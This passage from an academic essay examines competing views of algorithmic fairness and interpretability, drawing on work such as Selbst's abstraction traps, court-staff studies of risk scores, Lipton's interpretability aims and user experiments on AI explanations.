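| Theory | What is fairness for, and what justifies it? | Rewarding merit | Recognising that people start from different places |
| Relationship to society | Whose viewpoint counts, and where does the system end? | The employer's; it ends at the shortlist | The applicants'; it includes how managers chose whom to promote |
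| Unfairness | What violates fairness, who does it, and what harm follows? | A model that ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one | A company that penalises carers, who lose jobs and dignity |
| Protection | What should fairness provide, and to whom? | The same criteria for every individual | A chance for carers to explain gaps in their work history |
| Provision | Who has to act, and by what means? | Engineers, by testing the model | Managers, by hearing appeals |
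| Context | Where, how widely and when does fairness apply? | One rule for all stores, when the model ranks people | Case by case, including after a rejection |

The chain could easily settle some of these differences by testing the model and hearing appeals. Others depend on facts, such as whether managers used to pass over people with gaps in their work history. The people involved may still disagree about whether five years of caring should count against someone when it does predict slower promotion. Mulligan and colleagues applied the list in hindsight to the dispute over COMPAS, and one of them hoped to use it in pilot projects on pretrial risk scores in 16 California counties. The COMPAS example shows that the list can organise an existing argument, but doesn't show that using it earlier would have prevented the dispute.

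### Contested, or just wrong

A company could abuse the view that these terms are contested. Suppose its model read an applicant's exam grade from the wrong column. The company might answer her complaint by saying that reasonable people disagree about fairness.

She can reply that, on Gallie's account, a word is contested only if someone could defend a rival use of it. The head of recruitment believes in rewarding merit, and misreading a grade is unfair by that standard too. The error isn't fair by the standards of anyone in the table, so the chain has simply made a mistake.

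The dispute over the gap in her work history is a better candidate for a real contest, but evidence matters there too. If the chain's records showed that people with gaps did just as well once promoted, the head of recruitment would lose his main reason for counting the gap. In Gallie's sport, a brilliant performance by the fast team might convert a wavering supporter of another team but only impress the committed ones. He argued that this conversion can be rational, given what the waverer already valued. But he admitted that there may be no general principle for deciding which use of a term is best, and that people's preferences rest on differences of attitude that logic can't justify.

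People can therefore narrow such disputes by argument without ever finishing them, but the chain still has to send out 300 invitations, so an institution has to decide. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that communities should be able to define their norms together and change them over time. They say that a developer who fixes one definition in code is taking sides, and that doing so without a transparent process violates democratic ideals. They borrow the term "closure" from the sociology of technology for the point at which the relevant people treat a problem as solved. This can happen because someone has redefined the problem to suit a solution they already have. Fairness may look solved if computer scientists define it as something a computer can calculate, even though the people it is used to judge may have had no say in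 the definition.

An institution can have the authority to decide and still decide badly. Selbst and colleagues themselves say that law should not be the final standard, because it regularly leaves out ideas about discrimination that sociologists and psychologists accept. A better argument for institutions is that a legislature debates its choice in public and can reverse it after an election. Many courts and companies are much less open, so the argument is weaker for them.

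### What people mean by "algorithm"

The second claim concerns the unit of analysis, and the word "algorithm" shows why people disagree about it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required an algorithm to finish after a finite number of steps, define each step precisely, take inputs, and produce outputs with a specified relation to them. Each operation must also be basic enough for a person to do exactly with pencil and paper. By this definition, the supermarket's procedure for turning an application into a score is an algorithm, but the managers who wrote the old promotion records are not part of it.

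The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses "algorithm" to mean the overall process by which someone uses a computer to do something, including the choices people made while building the program and even how they present it to the public. On this definition, the managers are part of the algorithm. Computer scientists and other scholars don't always differ in their definitions, though. Nicholas Diakopoulos, another communications scholar, defines an algorithm as a series of steps but then says that algorithms can "make mistakes and operate with biases", which makes sense only if the word includes more than the steps. Kitchin (2014), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, writes as a social scientist but defines algorithms as sets of defined steps that process data to produce an output.

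An assessment can reach the opposite conclusion when it covers the institution using a tool rather than the tool alone. Suppose two counties buy the same tool to score people awaiting trial. One automatically releases everyone with a low score and gives everyone else a full hearing. The other automatically detains everyone with a high score, without a hearing. An audit of the scores would give both counties the same result. But a person wrongly given a high score would get a hearing in the first county and be jailed without one in the second.

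Selbst and colleagues go further, saying that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems and that applying the words to a technical tool on its own is a category error. This seems too strong. If the supermarket's software discarded every application from one town, no appeals procedure that relied on the software's list could make the process fair, and an engineer could find the fault without studying the company. Mulligan and colleagues more cautiously describe statistical criteria as conditions that may be unreasonable to violate. Meeting one may be necessary for fairness in particular cases, but it is never sufficient.

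### Five abstraction traps

Computer science students learn early to describe a program only by its inputs and outputs. This is called abstraction, and it lets the same software work on many problems. Selbst and colleagues, who had themselves worked on fairness in machine learning, describe five ways abstraction fails when the problem is fairness.

The framing trap is a failure to include everything that affects whether the result is fair. Suppose a tool recommends release for 700 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two racial groups, and its developer promises that there will be no gap between the groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but detains 100 people in the second whom the tool recommended releasing. The release rates are now 70% and 60%. The developer's promise was true of the tool's recommendations but not of the judge's decisions, which matter to defendants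 because they determine who is released.

People fall into the portability trap when they move a system to a setting it was not designed for. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and the same learning software can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor job performance. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Similarly, the label "fair" on a hiring tool reflects assumptions about hiring that may be false in a court, and assumptions about one court may be false in another.

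In the formalism trap, people mistake a formula for the full meaning of a concept. Firing a woman because of her sex is illegal, but firing her for stealing may not be. The outcome is the same, so a measure of outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. Which errors matter most also depends on the setting. Wrongly rejecting a résumé can end someone's chances, while wrongly accepting one leads to an unnecessary interview. In court, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

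New technology also changes how people behave, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the machine and interpret its results. The questionnaire behind COMPAS asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. If defendants realise the answer affects their score, some will lie, and the scores will no longer mean what they did when developers tested them. A risk score could also change a judge's priorities at sentencing. Preventing further crimes is only one of at least seven reasons for punishing people, but a judge who sees a number for how dangerous someone may be may pay less attention to other reasons, such as rehabilitation.

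The last is the solutionism trap, in which people never consider that the best solution might not involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial has options that don't require a risk score. It could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default or, as Mulligan and colleagues mention, send people reminders of their court dates. Selbst and colleagues advise developers to start with this trap and work back through the list, so that they consider whether to build a system before they consider how. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, reports that scholars in the humanities have called for "ethical refusal", which means questioning whether some technologies should exist.

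Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and did not count how many research projects fall into each trap. Others can at least check whether the framing trap matters, since it does only if the people who receive the scores don't simply follow them.

### What court staff did with the scores

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, along with five newsrooms in Paris and New York, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). She interviewed judges, defence lawyers, probation officers, reporters and editors. Managers liked to describe these organisations as modern and data-driven.

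Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores. Mulligan and colleagues quote an interview in which a senior judge said, "I don't look at the numbers." He said that the same case could get different decisions in different courts, or from the same judge two weeks apart, and that he thought this was justice. Some probation officers used the tools but changed the inputs until they got the score they considered right for the defendant. Christin called this "criteria tinkering". A former prosecutor distrusted the tools because he didn't know how staff had given the tests or what data they had used.

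In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin calls the gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithmic tools "decoupling". She found that legal professionals and journalists protected themselves from the tools in similar ways, by foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. Some writers, for example, avoided looking at newsroom software that tracked how many people read each article. The similarity suggests that the resistance was not peculiar to courts. However, four courts are too few to show how common it is, and people may not describe their own habits accurately. In 2020, Christin reported that other researchers were arguing against treating algorithms as something technical with neat boundaries.

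Later research supports the main finding but not always the explanation. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, which had recently introduced a risk tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The study attributes this to how the courts were organised, and argues that distrust of the tool or anxiety about automation can't explain it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) considers another motive. A score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the judge who relies on it, so judges have their own standing to consider when deciding how to use one.

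These studies show why it is hard to judge a court's fairness from its software. An auditor who tested the scores in the courts Christin studied would have been testing numbers that some judges never looked at and some probation officers had adjusted. Neither habit was necessarily good for defendants. A probation officer who changes an input may be correcting a crude tool or acting on a prejudice, and the interviews do not establish which. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a case in which judges systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, which reduced both its potential harms and its potential benefits.

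The senior judge's remark also shows how deeply people disagree about fairness. Legislatures adopted risk scores partly because they thought human bias led judges to treat similar defendants differently. The judge knew that his courts did not treat similar defendants similarly, as individual fairness requires, and he defended the variation as part of judging each case on its own terms.

### What is left to build and test

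An engineer might reasonably object that this view leaves her with nothing to do. She can compare error rates within days, but she can't redesign a court or measure every judge's attitudes. Also, if fairness belongs to the whole system, everyone who works on one part can say that the unfairness lies elsewhere.

Selbst and colleagues accept part of the complaint. They acknowledge that including every person and institution that affects a tool would eliminate the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical one and stating clearly what the analysis leaves out. For the tool that recommended equal release rates, that could mean a pilot study that records what judges do after they see the recommendations. The result would still be two percentages, but they would measure how many people judges released rather than how many the tool recommended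 for release.

A more detailed reply comes from de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, who studied a system that nobody had built yet. The Dutch public employment service, UWV, had invited companies to bid for software that would match jobseekers with vacancies by their skills. The tender ran to 17 documents, and de Troya and colleagues concentrated on the six that set out what the system had to do. They looked for important facts about the setting that the documents left out, and found gaps at four levels:

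- Algorithmic (the model and its data): the tender said that standardised data would improve the results, but it set no measure or minimum level of performance. It also did not require the supplier to compare performance between groups.
- Operational (the people using the system): caseworkers could send the supplier feedback about matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the system had suggested them.
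- Organisational (management and procedures): the design included no way for jobseekers to complain.
- Institutional (laws and norms): the tender cited data protection law but not the law against discrimination.

They followed the same five steps for each gap. For complaints, they first identified the level as organisational. Second, they noted that the tender had left out the possibility that jobseekers might want to challenge how the system treated them. Third, they worked out how the supplier's picture would then differ from the real setting: the company could design the software without any link to UWV's complaints staff. Fourth, they described the resulting limitation, which was that jobseekers might struggle to explain a problem or give up trying. Fifth, they identified the harm that could follow, which was that people could lose job opportunities because nobody corrected poor recommendations.

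De Troya and colleagues studied documents, so they could not show that the software would treat anyone badly. UWV may also have a complaints procedure that the tender did not mention. The study did show that a supplier could meet the written requirements without checking for discrimination, and that someone could notice this before any code existed. The gaps are specific enough to fix. One fix would be to compare the quality of matches for men and women, which is the sort of test that supporters of formal definitions recommend. Under the wider view, the engineer would have more to test, but other people would have to do some of the work. She can add a complaints form, but UWV has to employ someone who understands the system well enough to answer the complaints.

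## The view that the terms should give way to the purposes behind them

A jobseeker who complains to UWV about a poor match wants someone to correct it. She may not care whether the software is interpretable. On the third view, people should start from goals like hers and use whatever achieves them, even if it has nothing to do with interpretability. Supporters of this view have written mostly about interpretability and explanation, and much less about fairness.

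### Five things people want

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that researchers often declared their models interpretable without defining the word. He suspected that they were using it for several different ideas, so he looked for what they hoped to gain. They usually wanted something that the standard test of a model leaves out. Developers grade a model on how well it predicts recorded outcomes, but an employer also wants hiring to be legal and ethical, and nobody knows how to turn ethics into a number for a computer to maximize. Lipton found five aims:

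- Trust. If this means confidence that a model predicts well, an accurate model deserves it without any interpretation. But it can also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision.
- Causal insight. Researchers hope that the associations in a model, such as one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causes they can test.
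- Transfer. People want a model to keep working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them.
- Informativeness. A model may advise someone instead of deciding for them. A PhD student who asks where to publish learns little if her adviser just names a conference.
- Fair and ethical decisions. A court may want to know whether predictions of reoffending discriminate by race, which a figure for accuracy doesn't show.

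Lipton's example of transfer is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they had died less often in the records, a result of hospitals treating them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because asthma patients in those records would also have died less often.

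### Whether linear models are interpretable

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations. Researchers often say that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton replied that this depends on which of several properties they mean by "interpretable".

| Property | What it requires | Linear model | Deep network |
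|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Yes with ten inputs, no with thousands | Only if it is very small |
| Decomposability | Each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning | Yes with plain inputs, no with heavily processed ones | The inputs are often plain, but the inner steps usually aren't |
| Algorithmic transparency | People can prove how training will behave | Yes, it reaches a single solution | No |
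| Post-hoc explanation | A separate method provides useful information about the output | Possible | Sometimes easier, because people can display or compare what the network has learned |

Developers often have to give a linear model heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy. The model keeps its algorithmic transparency, but its weights no longer have a plain meaning.

Even plain weights can mislead. Lipton mentions that a model can link vaccination to either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on its other inputs. In an invented population, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, flu affects 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated. Among the young, the rates are 2% and 4%. The vaccinated have half the risk in both age groups, but overall 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu and only 72 of the 1,000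 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model will give vaccination a negative weight if it includes age and a positive weight if it doesn't. Both weights are easy to read, but someone who takes the positive one as advice will avoid the vaccine.

Labels can also make a model look clearer than it is. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* points out that a variable labelled "tree" seems more meaningful than an unlabelled part of a neural network, but someone still has to check that it tracks trees. The monthly income figure in Universal Credit needed the same kind of check, even though its label was clear.

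Lipton wanted anyone who claims interpretability to say which property they mean and, for post-hoc methods, to show that the explanation achieves a stated aim. He did not conclude that deep networks are the more interpretable kind of model. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he complained that researchers kept citing doctors who would reject an unexplained diagnosis, but few had asked doctors what they wanted. There are also demands that no explanation method can meet. For example, a chart of a model's weights will not help borrowers who insist that whoever judges them must understand what a loan is.

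### Krishnan's argument

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in "Against Interpretability" (2020), where she questioned whether opaque models pose a distinct problem at all. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People say that an interpretable algorithm is one they can understand, but not what understanding an algorithm involves. They might want to understand its output, its inner workings or the reasons that would justify the output.
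2. Until they settle this, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few inputs, is a correct definition of interpretability.
3. An account of how the algorithm reached an output may not justify the output. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes their neurons firing.
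4. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list the ends she discusses as justifying models, dealing with discrimination, and combining a model's output with human judgement.
5. People can describe these ends without using the word, and there may be other ways to achieve them. If they call opacity the problem, they have mistaken one possible solution for the problem and may overlook the others.

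She concluded that people should discuss the purposes directly where they can, but she did not claim that her case for abandoning the concept was decisive.

The last step is the most useful, and would still be useful if everyone agreed on a definition. Suppose the supermarket chain worries that its model penalizes carers. It can give the model pairs of applications that are identical except for a five-year gap in employment, and compare the scores. Some people would call the result an explanation and others wouldn't, but the chain can run the test without deciding who is right.

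Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick. They say interpretability might be valuable in itself, or it might be useful for many ends, as money is. The comparison with money points to a gap in her argument, since people save money partly because they don't know what they will need. The chain could test for carers only because someone had thought of them, whereas a doctor who could read the pneumonia model might notice the strange result for asthma without having suspected it. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly said that people need explanations if they can't fully specify what they want. Krishnan's advice therefore works best for ends that people can list in advance.

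### Reliability in place of explanation

If the purpose is to get correct answers, testing whether a model gives them could be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which clinical testing has shown to work, although scientists still don't completely understand how.

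Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to check a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the model if it performs well. People could then rely on it as they rely on a certified medicine. They also propose scientific study of how AI produces knowledge, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical work on what happens inside models. They object only to post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to win users' trust, and would keep interpretable models and tools for debugging.

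Some argue that explanations of complex models face a paradox. A complete account is too complicated for users to understand, while a simple one leaves out or misstates what the model does. But a statement can omit most of a model and still be true. For example, "With debts of $9,000 you would have got the loan" is short, and the bank can check it by running the model again with that figure. The paradox is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand the whole model, but less so for someone with a specific question.

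How far testing can replace explanation depends on the test. The pneumonia model would pass a comparison with old records. A clinical trial comparing hospitals that used the model with hospitals that didn't could expose its mistake if enough of the patients had asthma, but some of those patients might die. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues against relying on tested reliability alone. He thinks opacity is a problem when it undermines the purpose of ensuring that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it, or of helping clinicians make good decisions with it. A doctor may know that a model is right 90% of the time and still have to decide whether her patient is in the other 10%. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help her decide.

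A lending model's predictions are harder to check than a medical model's. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them to find out, though it would lose money on some. Even then, it would learn only how often the model was wrong, and an accurate model can still use information that it shouldn't.

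### Eight misconceptions

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, wrote for researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanation methods. They reject eight ideas that they consider common there:

1. Explanation methods don't need a purpose. Researchers present formulas and attractive images without establishing who would use them or for what.
2. One technique is best for everything. In fact, an engineer looking for bugs may need a different technique from a customer challenging a decision.
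3. Benchmarks work without a correct answer to compare against. Researchers choose a property, build a method to maximize it, and then beat rival methods that had other goals.
4. Explanations should match people's intuitions. An image that highlights what a person would look at may be persuasive even if the model used something else.
5. Deep networks happen to learn human concepts. But removing a neuron that responds to wings may hardly change how a network classifies birds.
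6. Every paper needs a study with human participants. Such studies can show which explanations help people, but what counts as an explanation is partly a conceptual question.
7. Explanation methods can be wrong. Researchers have tricked SHAP and similar tools into giving almost any explanation they wanted. Freiesleben and König reply that each tool correctly describes one aspect of a model, and that people read too much into the result.
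8. Feeding a model unrealistic inputs is a good way to explain it. Many methods do this, for example by combining an age of 19 with 30 years of employment. The model has never seen such a person, so its answer means little.

Freiesleben and König chose not to name offending papers, so they don't show how common each idea is. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports the general complaint, since it covered far more papers that proposed new methods than papers that tested any on users. The fifth item may be the most out of date, because the studies cited for the claim about neurons date from 2017 to 2021. The seventh is open to dispute. If a bank adjusted its model so that race had a SHAP value of zero, knowing that the value was calculated correctly would not do much to reassure a regulator.

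People who hold this view consider the first misconception the most important. Their remedy is to choose a purpose and then test whether a method serves it. A method for debugging should help developers find bugs, and a method for guiding rejected applicants should give them options they can use. Researchers can then compare methods that share a purpose. This would give supporters of formal definitions much of what they want, but with a separate measure for each purpose instead of one for explanation in general.

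### When purposes conflict

Moshkovitz and colleagues praised counterfactual explanations for having a clear objective, but someone still has to decide which inputs the explanation may change. Freiesleben and König use the example of age to show that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

Suppose the bank refuses a 62-year-old applicant with debts of $14,000. Its model would have approved her if she had owed $9,000, or if she had been 50 with the same debts. If she wants to know how to get a loan next year, the bank should leave age out of the search, because she can't become younger. The useful answer is to pay off $5,000. If she suspects age discrimination, the search has to include age, and the useful answer is that the bank would have lent to a younger person with the same debts.

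A bank that built its explanations only to guide action would never give her the second answer. Everything it told her would be true, but she might spend a year paying off debts when she had grounds for a complaint. The bank could give both answers, but only if it recognized that she might want the explanation for either reason. Neither answer would help her much to understand the model, since each describes only one way to change the result.

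Guiding applicants can also conflict with the bank's purpose. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, the share of their available credit that they have used, by asking for higher credit limits. If someone who owes $3,000 has their limit raised from $5,000 to $10,000, their ratio falls from 60% to 30%, although they owe the same amount and are no better able to repay it. An explanation that recommended this would help the applicant get the loan but make the score a worse guide to who will repay.

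### The case that networks already have explanations

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend the words. They say that philosophers have been developing accounts of scientific explanation since the 1940s, and that these already apply to neural networks. Their example is a network with 18 layers that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with experts 90% of the time across four categories. Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts to it:

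- In a deductive-nomological explanation, the event follows logically from laws and facts. The network's weights, together with the rule that it picks the most probable category, play the part of laws. The numbers that encode the image are the facts, and the classification follows from them.
- An inductive-statistical explanation shows that something was probable. The training procedure and the images used make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
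- A causal-mechanical explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to the result, in this case the signals passing through the network.
- A new mechanist explanation identifies the parts of a system and what they do, from the arrival of the image to the final output.

Each of these remains an explanation however complex it gets. A deduction with a million steps, for instance, is still a deduction. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and how hard depends on the person. So Erasmus and colleagues think the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is between accuracy and understanding. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, a network might have learned to output the absolute value of any number. Someone who enters only positive numbers can use a simpler explanation, that the network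 returns whatever they enter.

Beisbart and Räz object that this distinction is rather arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if explanations were already available. These researchers usually want to understand a model, rather than simplify a difficult explanation they already have.

Chalmers's test suggests that much of this dispute is verbal. Suppose the bank sent the rejected applicant a printout of its model's millions of weights and the calculation that led to her score. Erasmus and colleagues would call this an explanation, while Freiesleben and König would ask what purpose it served. If they stopped using the word "explanation", they could agree that the weights and calculation on the printout determine her score and that she can't use the printout.

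But Erasmus and colleagues also require the simpler version to have a definite relationship to the full one, such as approximating it or covering some of the same cases. A purpose alone does not guarantee this, since a false story about why the bank refused the applicant might still serve the purpose of calming her down. Lipton warned that developers could, perhaps unintentionally, optimize models to give plausible but misleading explanations. Freiesleben and König also want explanations to match what the model does, so they don't in practice judge explanations by purpose alone.

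### Whether a complaint needs an explanation

It is hard to contest a decision without an explanation of it. Lipton said an explanation helps only if it makes clear, falsifiable claims and there is some way to change the decision if those claims are false. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed this. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asked whether the explanations researchers were producing let affected people contest decisions. Babic and Cohen (2024) said the prevailing methods often can't guide action, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame.

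Others think that people who contest a decision need a justification more than an account of the algorithm. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability and procedural fairness better than knowing how the algorithm works. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm by its goal, a measure of how far it achieves that goal, and the evidence for this. In medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments that patients can appeal a decision on a fair basis only if the tools are explainable, and replies that good reasons and an opportunity to challenge the decision are enough.

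What the 62-year-old needs depends on her complaint. If the bank wrongly recorded a payment as missed, she needs to see her file and have the bank rerun the model with the correct record, which doesn't require anyone to explain the model. If she thinks the bank refuses too many people, she needs to know that it treats a default as four times as costly as a lost customer, and why. Knowing how the model works would not help her dispute that ratio.

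If a loan applicant thinks the bank counted her age against her, she needs to know whether age affected the result. She can't learn this from her file or from evidence that the model is accurate on average. Someone has to find out what the output depended on, and a report of what they find is an explanation, whatever people call it. An auditor might get the answer without looking inside the model, by changing her age and running it again. But this test would miss the effect of other inputs that correlate with her age, such as the length of her credit history, so the auditor would need to know more about how the model uses the rest of her file.

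## Whether explanations make models understood

An auditor may be able to work out exactly how the bank's model used the 62-year-old's file, but the applicant still has to make sense of what the auditor writes. Kroll and colleagues told their audience in 2018 that receiving an explanation hardly ever helps people understand a model better, though developers often assume it does. Researchers have now tested this assumption on thousands of people.

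### What people want from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, even though the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

The 2018 tutorial borrowed Miller's point that explanations are contrastive. The right answer depends on the alternative the person has in mind, which Miller calls the foil. An applicant refused a loan might ask why the bank turned her down but lent to her sister. If the sisters have similar debts, the answer may be a missed payment. If she asks why the bank turned her down this year but lent to her last year, and she missed the payment before last year's loan, the answer may be that her debts have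 grown. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal. A feature attribution compares her with a baseline the developer chose, often an average over other applicants, which may not be the comparison she had in mind.

People usually want only one or two causes, and they find statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them, so telling the applicant that 35% of people with her score default won't help her much. The explanation she needs depends on what she already knows, so Miller treats explanation as a kind of conversation. In his example, a user asks a program why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods, which the user could not have known from the first answer.

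Most of this research is about how people explain things to each other, and an explanation that people like may still mislead them. If applicants are happy with one or two causes, a bank could leave out the cause they would have objected to.

### Four ways an explanation can succeed

Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score for each applicant, along with an explanation, and makes the final decision herself. Researchers could measure several things:

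- Felt understanding: whether she believes that she understands the model.
- Correct prediction: whether she can work out what score the model would give another applicant.
- Appropriate reliance: whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
- Better decisions: whether she makes fewer mistakes than she would with the score alone.

Studies that measure different items on this list can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

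### Explanations with nothing in them

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real and empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got real explanations, which covered calories, nutrients and how certain the system was. Another ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten got no explanations.

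| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were too small to establish the size of any effect, and all participants had a background in IT. Still, the result is a reason to distrust questionnaires about understanding. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, because comparing real explanations with none can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any reason.

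Later studies disagree about whether bad explanations mislead people. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people with an unreliable system on a task where they could hardly judge its answers. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of those who saw plausible but bogus explanations followed the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and people may be harder to mislead about pop songs because they already have opinions about them.

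### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The researchers measured what people did as well as what they felt. In the main comparison, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any differences came from how the researchers presented the model.

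People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best, which is good evidence that a simple, visible model is easier to understand in at least one sense. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

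The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might be expected to help them notice the problem.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People who could predict the model's price may also have stuck too close to it. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Participants who got no warning were again worse at correcting the price when they saw the weights, but there was no significant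 difference among those who were warned.

So the harm depended on how people used the model, and simple changes to the procedure could remove it. The experiments covered laypeople and one kind of model, and other users may gain more from seeing the weights. The researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for and had time to look, had used the visible weights to find apartments that the model would misprice.

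### Whether decisions improve

Studies before 2020 often reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that these systems were usually much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to follow a system that was better at the task.

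Bansal and colleagues set a harder test by choosing tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words or a short written argument for the answer.

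On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw a standard explanation were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations never significantly improved their accuracy, even when a person wrote them.

The explanations did affect reliance. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. To see how these effects can cancel out, imagine that the loan officer's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants:

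| | Follows correct advice | Overrules wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Score and explanation | 66 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 70 |

The explanation makes the user follow the model more often without helping her tell when it is wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time, following it more often would improve her decisions, because she would see far more correct advice than wrong advice. This effect alone may account for the better decisions in the earlier studies. It also matters for current systems, which are much more capable than the ones in these experiments.

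Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, so they may have learned to trust the AI less.

People also felt helped even when their accuracy barely changed. On beer reviews, 70% of those who got the best human-written explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

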